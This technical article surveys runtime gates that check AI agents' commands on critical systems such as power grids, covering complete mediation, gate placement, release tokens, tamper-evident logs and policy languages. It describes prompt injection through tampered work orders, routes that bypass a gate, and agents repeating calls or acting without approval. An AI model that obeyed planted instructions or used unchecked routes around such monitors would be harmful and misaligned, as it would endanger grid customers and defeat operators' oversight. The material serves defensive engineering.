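# Runtime verification and validation of AI agent actions in critical systems

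## AI agents on critical systems and the idea of a runtime check

Runtime verification and validation of AI agent actions is a safety practice for *critical systems*, which are systems whose failure can cause death, injury, environmental damage or the loss of an essential service. Examples include power grids, chemical plants and telephone networks. An *agent* is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses actions and issues them through software tools. Software outside the agent checks each proposed action just before it takes effect, then allows, blocks, changes or escalates it. Engineers separately establish that the check enforces the right rules. In the literature, this software is called a monitor, a guard, a shield or, most plainly, a *gate*.

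Industrial plants have long used automatic checks to block unsafe commands. For example, an interlock keeps a valve shut while the pressure behind it is too high, no matter who turns the switch. AI agents raise new questions about how to block such commands because they take instructions in ordinary language from many sources, not all trustworthy, and turn those instructions into commands for machines.

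### From a line of text to an open breaker

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) that this training objective does not enforce Kirchhoff's laws or the thermal limit of a power line.

An AI model acts through *tool calls*. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name and the fields it needs. The model writes a request in the required format, and ordinary software reads it, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model as text. The agent repeats this until it finishes the task. Some tools only search a manual, but others are the control system's own interface, and a request to one of those can move physical equipment.

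The route runs through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, divides OT into levels. From bottom to top, they are: sensors and actuators; local controllers; the supervisory systems from which operators watch and command the process; site-wide systems; and business networks. To open a power line, the supervisory system sends a command to a controller in the substation, the controller trips a breaker, and the line's current shifts at once to the remaining lines.

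*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes how this can go wrong in a grid control room. Someone has tampered with a work order so that it instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent issues an "open branch" command (a branch is a line or transformer in the network model). The identifier is valid and the other fields are correct, so software that checks only the format accepts the command. But opening the line may cut off part of the network or push neighbouring lines past their ratings. Rafy calls the underlying weakness action blindness, meaning that the agent can write a valid command without registering what it would do to the grid.

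### What agents do in late 2026

How much such an error matters depends on who acts on the agent's output. An agent may give advice that a person weighs with other information, recommend a specific action for an operator to approve, or execute actions without anyone approving each one.

Power utilities most often use AI for advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs among the uses. In July 2026, the operator of a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan launched an AI platform for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. Its staff say in Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) that planning is now faster, and that working out the expected inflow of water and the operating plan takes about 10 minutes instead of one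 to two hours.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has gone further with language models. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (2025), Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a pilot to help staff check requests to take equipment out of service, and promised that the AI's suggestions would stay advisory. The system is now in production. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, specialised agents analyse more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at the vendor, OATI, but this account of human authority matches the operator's original plan.

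Power grids in two Chinese cities have moved on to using AI for recommendations. In Hangzhou, an agent named Guangqing drafts plans for shifting load between substations, and dispatchers issue their orders from those plans. A shift leader quoted in *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), a *Zhejiang Daily* report, says this saves at least half an hour per plan. In Shenzhen, a dispatch model reviews a switching ticket, the written sequence of steps for an operation, in ten-odd seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for a dispatcher. The same model filters alarms, and has cut the signals a dispatcher must watch from 750 a day to fewer than 50, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (科技日报 [*Science and Technology Daily*], 2026).

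Human approval is a weaker safeguard in these cases than it sounds. If a dispatcher has no time to work out a second plan on a record-load afternoon, they approve the first one only formally. Rafy also warns that repeated suggestions can cause automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes. The alarm filter is even harder to supervise, because an alarm it wrongly discards never reaches the person who might have objected. This year the Shenzhen model also began to help work out how the grid restores itself after a fault. Restoring 10-kilovolt equipment now takes 1.5 minutes on average, so the model is close to acting rather than only recommending.

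Some agents also execute actions directly. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom put into operation RAN Guardian, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini models and monitors the German mobile network. In its first month it triggered more than 100 remedial actions on its own around Christmas markets, as Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. During the February carnival season it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load.

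Industrial plants have a longer record with AI controllers that don't use language models. One has run part of a distillation process at a synthetic-rubber works in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The company, ENEOS Materials, then let it set the valves directly. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Rule-based limits constrain it, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in force. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," the company's Yoshiro Sakura said. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa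 commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that controllers of the same family now run acid-gas removal at an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they are also tied into the plant's existing safety functions.

Language models already act on a mobile network, and learned controllers already act on chemical processes. On the power grid, the language-model agents in California and Hangzhou do not operate equipment themselves. Rafy lists four experimental grid agents that do execute actions (GAIA, PowerAgent, Grid-Agent and GridMind) and finds no report that any of them has a deterministic check on the physical consequence of each action before it is released. Grid-Agent comes closest, with a second agent that tests proposals in a sandbox. Other laboratories are building tools for control rooms where an operator stays in charge. Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National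 Laboratory has designed agents that call conventional power-flow solvers and re-run the safety analysis on their own recommendations. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm tool whose AI model runs on the premises.

Some researchers expect agents to gain authority gradually. 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, reports a three-stage plan for grid dispatch from South China University of Technology. Specialised agents first help overloaded dispatchers, then work across the control room's desks, and finally layered agents carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. ENEOS followed a similar progression with two valves.

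### Why testing the model beforehand is not enough

Developers can and should test an agent before connecting it to anything. The ENEOS case is a good argument for this, but engineers could simulate most of the conditions its controller would operate in. The controller took in process data and moved two valves, a job that operators had done by hand about every 15 minutes.

An agent that reads work orders has no fixed limits on its inputs, because a work order may contain anything a person can write. Even if the agent passes a test, it may fail the same test later. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs.

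The plant also changes. Opening a given line may be harmless on a mild night and dangerous the next afternoon, when a neighbouring line is out for repair. The standard 14-bus test network that Rafy uses has 20 branches, each of which can be in or out of service, so it has 2^20 combinations, more than a million, before the load is varied. Operators would never run most of them, but Hangzhou's network has 9,517 lines, and no test campaign will cover the combinations that its operators do run. A check at the moment of action has to deal only with the present state.

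An attacker can also deceive an agent deliberately through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it consults as one stream of tokens, and Rafy considers separating the two an unsolved problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In a control room, the instructions could be planted in a vendor's manual, an equipment description, a note on an alarm or the tampered work order. Filters can search for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can rephrase, and a test suite contains only the attacks its makers thought of. A gate that examines the agent's commands doesn't need to detect the injection, because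 it treats the agent as a source of arbitrary well-formed commands and evaluates each by its effect.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

Finally, the tested model may not stay in service for long. Vendors replace models every few months, and each replacement puts earlier test results in doubt. Freezing the model avoids that problem, but a frozen model loses accuracy as the process around it diverges from its training data, which CISA calls model drift.

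In a May 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. This is sensible, but it rules out much of what grid operators hope to get from agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives finer criteria for deciding when agents need automated checks during operation. The need grows with the stakes of an action, the difficulty of reversing it, and the range of tools and memory the agent has. Opening a power line is a high-stakes action, and it can be harder to reverse than it appears, because an operator can close the breaker again in seconds but the resulting outage may take hours to repair. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor will overwhelm operators or miss the failures that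 matter.

### One request, start to finish

A gate changes the outcome of the tampered work order. The steps below follow Rafy's prototype, and most designs have some version of each.

The agent reads the work order and proposes to open the line. It has no credentials for the breaker, so it can only forward the proposal.

Software then converts the proposal into a typed command, which has fixed fields and must come from a closed list. Rafy's list has four entries: change a generator's output, open a branch, disconnect a share of the load at one point, or do nothing. A proposal fails at this step if it is not on the list or if it names a branch number that does not exist. The agent's command passes because the attacker wanted a valid one.

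The gate then checks the command by computing a function, G(x, a) in Rafy's notation, where x is the current state of the grid and a is the command. The gate uses a power-flow calculation to predict the state the command would produce. G equals 1 if the command is well formed and the predicted state lies inside a defined set of safe states. Otherwise G equals 0, and the gate does not release the command to the control system. Here the predicted load on a neighbouring line is above its rating, so G is 0 and the breaker stays closed.

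When the gate rejects an agent's command, a *fallback* action or controller must take over. Rafy's prototype takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. An operator who sees "branch overload" on the list has a reason to recheck the work order.

The gate also writes a log entry with a fingerprint of the grid state, the command, the verdict and the reason. Each entry includes a digest computed from the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later digest and exposes the tampering. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Rafy's log would show what the agent had done and why the gate reached its verdict, but an investigator would still need the work order itself, so the utility has to store what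 the agent read as well as what it requested.

The grid also has older defences. Protective relays would probably disconnect an overloaded neighbouring line before it was damaged, but disconnecting it would risk a wider outage.

Rafy acknowledges that this kind of gate does not remove the planted instruction from the agent, keep confidential data from leaking, or judge whether an operator's purpose is legitimate. It also does not cover advice, which causes harm when a person believes a wrong number. For advice, Rojas and colleagues propose a parallel rule that a trusted solver must compute every figure, and the figure must pass a check, before an operator sees it.

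### Verification and validation

*Verification* establishes that such a system conforms to its written specification, while *validation* establishes that the specification, and the system as a whole, meet the real need. Suppose the gate's specification forbids any flow above a line's rating, and the gate always enforces this, but someone entered one line's rating 20% too high. The gate passes verification but fails validation because it lets that line overheat.

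Verification traditionally happens before a system runs. Engineers test a sample of cases, or prove mathematically that a model of the system satisfies its specification in every case. *Runtime verification* checks the running system instead. It compares a *trace*, the ordered record of actions and results that the gate can read, with a formal specification. Order matters in a rule such as "never re-energise a line until the repair crew has reported clear", because a command that is correct after the report could kill someone if sent before it. Software can turn a rule like this into a small monitor that records whether the report has arrived.

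The name "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop on problems that fall between testing and formal proof. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, working on spacecraft and rover software at NASA's Ames Research Center, built some of the early tools. These checked single runs of Java programs against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating the order in which events must happen. A monitor covers only the run it is checking, but it needs no model of the program's internals. The method therefore suits language models, whose internals nobody can yet specify.

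Plain runtime verification may report a violation without preventing it. For example, it can work as designed and still report that the crew was on the line only after the breaker has closed. *Runtime enforcement* can also intervene to stop a violating action from taking effect. To do this, the gate must sit between the agent and the breaker and finish checking each command before it goes out.

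## Making every action pass through the check

A gate that correctly checks every command it receives can still fail to protect the breaker, because some commands may reach the breaker by another route. Security engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and most gates for AI agents are based on their solution.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It worried that malicious users with legitimate accounts would write programs to reach data they were not cleared for. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan, built around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do.

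*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) sets three requirements for the monitor. The system must invoke it on every access, which engineers now call *complete mediation*. The monitor must be tamper-proof. It must also be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely, which the study equates with being able to prove it correct.

If a user can alter the monitor, its approvals cannot be trusted. If designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If engineers cannot show that the monitor works in all cases, they have no basis for certifying the system.

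Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system did not itself qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

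An AI agent is much like Anderson's malicious user. It has legitimate access, it can often write and run programs, and a planted instruction can turn it to someone else's purposes. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a gate for coding agents, therefore assumes that the agent may be fully hostile and runs outside the agent's virtual machine.

### One open route is enough

Rafy proves that no command released by the grid gate takes the modelled grid outside its safe set. The proof assumes that every request to an actuator passes through the gate, that the actuator executes only what the gate has released, and that the gate predicts each command's effect exactly. If a maintenance login can also send commands directly to the breaker, the theorem still holds for released commands, but the utility can no longer use it to predict what the breaker will do. Sending 99% of commands through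 the gate doesn't solve this, because an attacker will use the path that bypasses it.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), which presents a gate for cloud infrastructure, calls this assumption closed execution and states that its guarantees do not extend to systems with other execution routes. A gate that checks tool calls cannot establish closed execution by itself. As Hempel and colleagues point out, complete mediation is then an assumption about the gate's deployment, so engineers must confirm it at each site.

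*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) defines the action surface as closed for a given action if the system checks or denies every available path that could produce the same effect. The definition refers to effects because one effect can have several causes. For example, an operator can open a power line from the control room or at the substation, so a gate on the control-room route alone does not close the surface.

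### Where a gate can sit

A *harness* is the ordinary software around a language model that runs its tool calls and returns the results. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 kinds of path from a model's decision to an effect in the world. These include calls to remote and local tools, programs the harness starts, and work it delegates to other agents. The paper then works out which paths a gate would check under eight designs, one of which has no gate. The table gives the results for the main positions, except in its last row, which follows Rafy's design.

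| Position of the gate | What it can read | What it cannot read | Kinds of path checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway before the tool servers | The full content of each request that passes through it | Anything the agent does without calling those servers | 1, or 3 if calls to local tool servers also pass through it |
| The harness's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session context | Effects that do not begin as a tool call | 5 |
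| Policy engine at the dispatch point, where the harness hands a call to a tool | Argument values | Tool name, session context, and effects that do not begin as a tool call | 5 |
| Operating-system kernel | File names, network addresses and the history of each process | The content of messages, and which tool or task an operation belongs to | Up to 13 |
| Control network or device | The final command and the plant's measurements | The agent's task and the documents it has read | Not studied |

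On a general-purpose computer, a gate that covers more actions gets less readable detail about each one. The kernel is the part of the operating system that handles every file and network operation, so a gate there covers nearly everything. But an action that would appear at a gateway as "open branch 7" appears in the kernel as "this process sent data to that address". The kernel gate also picks up the activity of unrelated programs. In *ActPlane*, which describes a kernel-level gate, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra coverage is worthwhile because a check on tool calls misses whatever a program does after the tool starts it. ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more policy violations than the alternatives they tested. Coverage does not explain all of that gain, since one of the alternatives also worked in the kernel but did not tell the agent why it refused an action.

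A shell command is harder to interpret than a typed grid command, wherever the gate is placed. *Tether* (2026), a gate for agents that work through a terminal, therefore uses one component to infer what a command means and a separate one to apply the policy.

The conflict between coverage and detail largely disappears near the equipment. Commands from the agent, other software and control-room staff all reach the same control interface in a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. A gate there can also compare each command with the state of the plant, which matters because a valid login does not make a command safe. *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss* (2026) addresses this problem for distributed energy resources (DER), such as rooftop solar and batteries. However, the gate cannot check whether anyone asked for the command or why. For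 a power line, the strongest arrangement is probably a gate at the control interface that decides whether each command runs, plus a second check near the agent, where the work order is still readable.

Delay rarely settles the choice of position:

- **Gateway.** He and Yu's gate adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds, of which evaluating the policy takes 6.8.
- **Dispatch point.** Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured a median of 67.6 milliseconds for their company's gate. Almost all of it goes on starting a new process for each call, and classifying the command takes under about one millisecond.
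- **Kernel and virtual machine.** ActPlane adds 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks, and up to 8.4% to a heavier job, compiling an operating-system kernel. Kairos, at the edge of a virtual machine, adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.
- **Control interface.** Rafy's check takes a median of 0.18 milliseconds, on a network of only 14 buses.

Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage but not delay, so there is no comparable figure for the harness's built-in permission checks. The measured delays are all short compared with the time a language model takes to produce a command.

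A gate becomes slow when it uses its own language model. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts requests to the kernel and handles routine ones with fixed rules and stored decisions. A language model evaluates the rest, and this adds 47 seconds to an average programming task. That delay may be tolerable for unattended software work, but a dispatcher with an overloaded line has less time.

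Joos and Pradel also show why the check must finish before the action begins. In one of their tests, a tool that was supposed to validate a software patch also deleted a system file. An older defence detected the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent completed its task. Similarly, a utility that detects a wrong breaker command just after the breaker opens is too late to prevent it from opening.

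### What guardscope measured

Toyoda and colleagues also tested their analysis on running systems by setting up each design on cloud servers with real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway and ActPlane as the kernel-level gate. A script replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run was identical. An independent sensor recorded the activity visible to the kernel.

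They then compared the gate's log with the sensor's record and classified each action as *checked* if it crossed the gate, *bypassed* if it took effect without crossing it, or *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. Before each run, they issued an action that the gate had to refuse, and started the run only after it did. This kept them from mistaking a gate that was still starting up for one that actions could bypass.

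With a gateway and the harness's permission checks both switched on, the system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation. Adding the gateway provided more detail about the same calls but did not increase coverage. Five of the 15 kinds of path cross no enforcement point below the kernel level, so no combination of gateways and harness checks will cover them. Most of the deployed products that the researchers classified use the designs with narrower coverage.

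ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, fewer than a gate in the kernel could. It refused one of those it checked, and missed all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel-level gate checks only the operations to which its developers have attached it, so "up to 13" in the table is a maximum. The two approaches complement each other, and on these figures they would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

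This is good evidence, but only about the four paths that the experiment used. The 15 actions are repeats of those four kinds, and the results for the other 11 rest on the researchers' reading of the designs. An action also counted as "checked" if it crossed the gate, even if the gate applied a bad rule to it. The agents worked on ordinary servers, with no control network attached. A utility could still use the method to test a vendor's claim that its gate covers everything, by running a known set of actions and comparing the gate's log with an independent record.

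### Closing the other routes

The most effective way for designers to reduce the number of paths that need checking is to withhold credentials. Organisations often give a cloud agent a standing account with broad permissions and then ask it to send its requests through a gate, but a hijacked agent can bypass the gate and use the account directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore requires that agents, and the software wrapped around them, hold no standing credentials for making changes. Rafy's agent likewise has no standing credentials for the breaker.

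The gate holds the credentials instead. In He and Yu's system, it issues a short-lived token for each approved action. The token grants only the access that action needs and expires when the action is complete. Most of guardscope's 15 paths then pose much less risk to the grid, because an agent that reaches the control interface by an unchecked path has no credentials to use it. This works only if the agent cannot obtain credentials elsewhere, such as a password left in a configuration file.

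A release token should authorise one exact command, once. The gate computes a digest of the command it has approved and puts it in the token, and the component that operates the equipment recomputes the digest before acting. Both must first put the command into a single standard form, as *Faramesh* (2026) specifies, or two spellings of the same command could receive different verdicts. *PACE* (2026) adds the state of the system to the token. Suppose a gate issues a token for opening each of two parallel lines, either of which is safe to open while the other is in service. Opening the first line changes the state, which invalidates the token for the second.

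Single-use tokens do not prevent a repeated action. Suppose an operator approves disconnecting a tenth of the load at one point, and the command succeeds but the reply is lost on the network. The agent asks again, the gate issues a new token, and more customers lose power than the operator agreed to. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three families of models in 10,152 trials with similarly uncertain outcomes, and found that the agents frequently repeated the call. The paper proposes a permanent record, which survives crashes, of each human approval and how many times it may be used. The equipment's controller must also recognise a repeated request and not carry it out again, because the record limits only how many uses of an approval the gate releases, and the load could still disconnect more than once.

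Network rules can block other routes around the check. In guardscope's runs, a rule that blocked all outgoing connections except those through the gateway stopped both of the direct network actions, and the kernel record confirmed this. On an industrial site, segmentation similarly allows only named machines to communicate across the boundary between two levels of the OT network. Industrial security standards cover segmentation in detail. Rafy considers segmentation and access control necessary, but notes that neither can establish whether a particular command is safe in the grid's current condition.

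Limiting an agent to a short list of tools also helps. *Grid-Orch* (2026), an agent for simulating distribution grids, can reach its simulator only through 36 defined tools and cannot run arbitrary code in it.

Finally, the gate must block any action it cannot check, which engineers call failing closed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* blocks a request if a signature check fails or if it cannot reach the service that lists withdrawn permissions. He and Yu's gate does the same when it cannot read a command or complete a check. Failing closed reduces availability, because anyone who can disable the gate can also stop the agent. A plant that depends on the agent therefore needs a backup for it.

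### What a tamper-evident log proves

The log in Rafy's prototype is a *hash chain*, in which each digest depends on the one before. A hash function H turns any text into a short digest, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same digest. For each new record r_t, the logger computes

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ r_t),

where h_{t−1} is the previous digest and ‖ joins the two together. When Rafy altered one verdict in a test, verification failed as it should.

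Someone who controls the whole log can alter a record and recompute everything after it. An auditor can detect this only with a copy of a later digest, stored where that person cannot write. Rafy calls this copy a trusted checkpoint. The chain does not protect records made since the last checkpoint. Taneja and Weber add a signature to each record, using a key that the operator holds.

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the checkpoint, but the records may have been false or incomplete when the gate wrote them. The chain still verifies if the logger hashes a false measurement, or if a command bypasses the gate and leaves no record. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this limit in their own product, which runs on the same machine as the agent. Its signed records reveal edits to the history, but nothing in the design prevents the agent from disabling the gate for future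 actions. They say it only partly meets Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance.

Entries missing from a gate's log can be found only by comparing the log with a second record. Toyoda and colleagues treat the log as a set of claims and check them against the kernel's record. A utility could similarly check its gate's log against the breaker operations recorded by its substations. If a breaker has moved without a matching release from the gate, a protective trip or an operator's order, there is an open route around the gate that somebody needs to find.

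### What the grid example has to trust

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Rafy lists five items for the grid gate:

- the gate itself, which must apply its rule as written;
- the estimate of the grid's current state, from the point at which the measurements have entered the system;
- the network model in the *digital twin*, the computational model with which the gate predicts what a command would do;
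- the set of limits that engineers have configured, such as line ratings;
- the access-control policy on the actuators, which keeps every other route shut.

The list does not include the agent, its language model or the work order. The main attraction of the design is that the utility can therefore replace the model without redoing the proof. But the list should also include the gate's computer and operating system, the place where the gate keeps its credentials, and the substation controller, which has to execute the released command and no other. Rafy's second item also leaves out the sensors, because it begins after the measurements have come in. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) observes that earlier work, including Rafy's, never tested a gate with corrupted evidence that the agent also relied on.

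Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small, is the hardest to meet with modern software. Rafy's calculation is a good candidate because it solves one set of linear equations and compares the results with limits. *Agenra* (2026) runs its authorisation decisions in a core whose properties its developers proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It still relies on the Python code that carries calls to the core, the behaviour of external tools, and the judgement of the people who approve requests. Zheng and colleagues count only ActPlane's enforcement engine and its highest-level policy as trusted. They exclude attacks on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, although Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many.

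A language model cannot meet the requirement, because nobody can prove that it will judge every case correctly. Hempel and colleagues use one, but they keep it out of the trusted base by limiting its authority. Fixed rules decide most actions, and the model decides only those that the policy defers to it. If an attacker fools the model, it may approve a harmful action, but it cannot let any action bypass the gate.

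Under Anderson's rule about exempt programs, the list for the grid should also include any emergency login that lets an engineer operate the breaker without the gate. A utility will want to keep such a login in case the gate fails, but it must protect the login as carefully as the gate and prevent the agent from using it.

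## Which rules a checker can enforce

A gate that no command can bypass still stops only what its *policy* forbids. The policy is the set of rules the gate applies, written so that a machine can evaluate them. Some rules concern a single command, others depend on what happened earlier, and a few that sound reasonable cannot be enforced by any gate.

### From one command to a history

The simplest rule limits a single command. "Never change a generator's output by more than 20 megawatts in one command" depends only on a number in the command, so the gate doesn't need to store earlier commands. Rafy's overload check is nearly as simple. It also uses the grid's current state, but not the agent's earlier actions.

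An agent can get around a limit on single calls by splitting a large change into small ones. For example, three 15-megawatt commands would pass a limit that blocks one 45-megawatt command. The gate has to keep a running total to prevent this.

Other rules require the gate to record particular events. To enforce "No breaker operation without prior approval for that breaker", the gate must store which breakers have approvals. If it stored only that some approval had arrived, an approval for breaker 12 would also allow operations on breaker 7.

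A timed rule also depends on when actions happen. Rafy's check would let an agent open and close the same breaker repeatedly, wearing out the mechanism, as long as each resulting state was safe. A rule of "at most two actuations in six hours" prevents that, but the gate must store the time of each operation and rely on the clock that supplied it.

### Languages for rules about calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about single tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted names or a text pattern. A grid operator could allow output changes of up to 20 megawatts on listed generators and forbid opening the line that feeds a hospital. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then returns an error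 message so the agent can try something else.

A fixed policy has to permit everything that any task might need. Progent instead uses a language model to write a narrow policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model then proposes changes as the agent gathers information, and an instruction planted in that information might cause it to add a permission for the attacker.

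Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where P′ is the proposed policy. If this holds, the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

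The Progent paper tests its system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with Progent's first policy alone, and 1.0% when Progent could also update the policy. Progent approved every expansion automatically in these runs, so monotonic confinement did not contribute to the reduction. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so few updates needed review.

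Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the calls a task needs. Its guarantee also depends on a correct policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this a main limitation, because people who write policies by hand make mistakes and leave things out.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use a different format. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. A breaker rule could look like this:

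```
rule @inspect_opening
trigger open_breaker
check !has_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to open a breaker without approval, a person must confirm the command. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the language model to reconsider.

The condition `has_approval` is an ordinary Python function that the rule's author supplies. It can read the agent's earlier actions, so AgentSpec can express rules that depend on them. But the difficult part of such a rule is then in the function, which someone has to check separately for every rule.

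In tests with a simulated household robot, Wang and colleagues' rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, including fire and electric shock. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented failures in all eight driving scenarios that had led a self-driving system to break traffic laws or get stuck. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds on average for the robot and for a programming agent.

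The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards but provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has listed. Some rules, however, do generalise. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of permitted targets, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases.

### Rules about order

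Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a language for rules about the order of actions, called Agent-C. The breaker rule fits on one line:

Before(open_breaker(id = b1), True, approve(id = b2), b1 == b2)

The agent may open a breaker (b1) only if an earlier call approved the same breaker (b2). "True" means the rule applies to every breaker. Other constructs require an action to follow another action, to happen at least once, or to satisfy a condition every time.

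Rules can also use the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. In one of the tests, a shop's agent may look up an order only after it has successfully checked the customer's identity, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

Agent-C translates the rules into logic and adds the proposed call to the trace. An SMT solver then checks whether any continuation of that trace could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and the model generates another. Agent-C can back up and regenerate only part of an open-weight model's output, but with a commercial model it has to discard the call and prompt again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied before Agent-C released a call, it still complies afterwards.

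Agent-C was tested on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and on additional tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break the policy. The table shows the retail results. "Completed" counts only tasks the agent finished without breaking the policy.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks: followed policy | Ordinary tasks: completed | Adversarial tasks: harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
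| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The 100% scores follow from the proof, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, since a stricter gate might be expected to reduce completions. It probably happens because the agent learns from a rejected call which step it has skipped. The AgentSpec row calls for some caution, because Kamath and colleagues wrote those rules themselves and a different encoding might have done better. There were also only 17 adversarial retail tasks.

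Across the ordinary retail and airline tasks, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the data its rules refer to. That is reasonable for a test database but not for a power grid, where the gate would have to check the state again at the moment of release, as PACE does.

### One formula, symbol by symbol

Engineers who monitor software have a more general notation for such rules, *metric first-order temporal logic*. A version of the breaker rule in which approvals expire after eight hours is

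□ ∀b. ( open(b) → ◆[0,8] approved(b) )

From left to right, it reads:

- **□** "At every moment,
- **∀b** for every breaker b,
- **open(b)** if there is a command to open b,
- **→** then
- **◆[0,8]** at some moment between zero and eight hours ago
- **approved(b)** there was an approval for b."

The logic is *temporal* because □ and ◆ refer to moments in time, and *metric* because the brackets measure how long ago something happened. It is *first-order* because b can stand for any breaker, including one installed after the engineer wrote the rule. Using the same b on both sides stops an approval for breaker 12 from releasing breaker 7.

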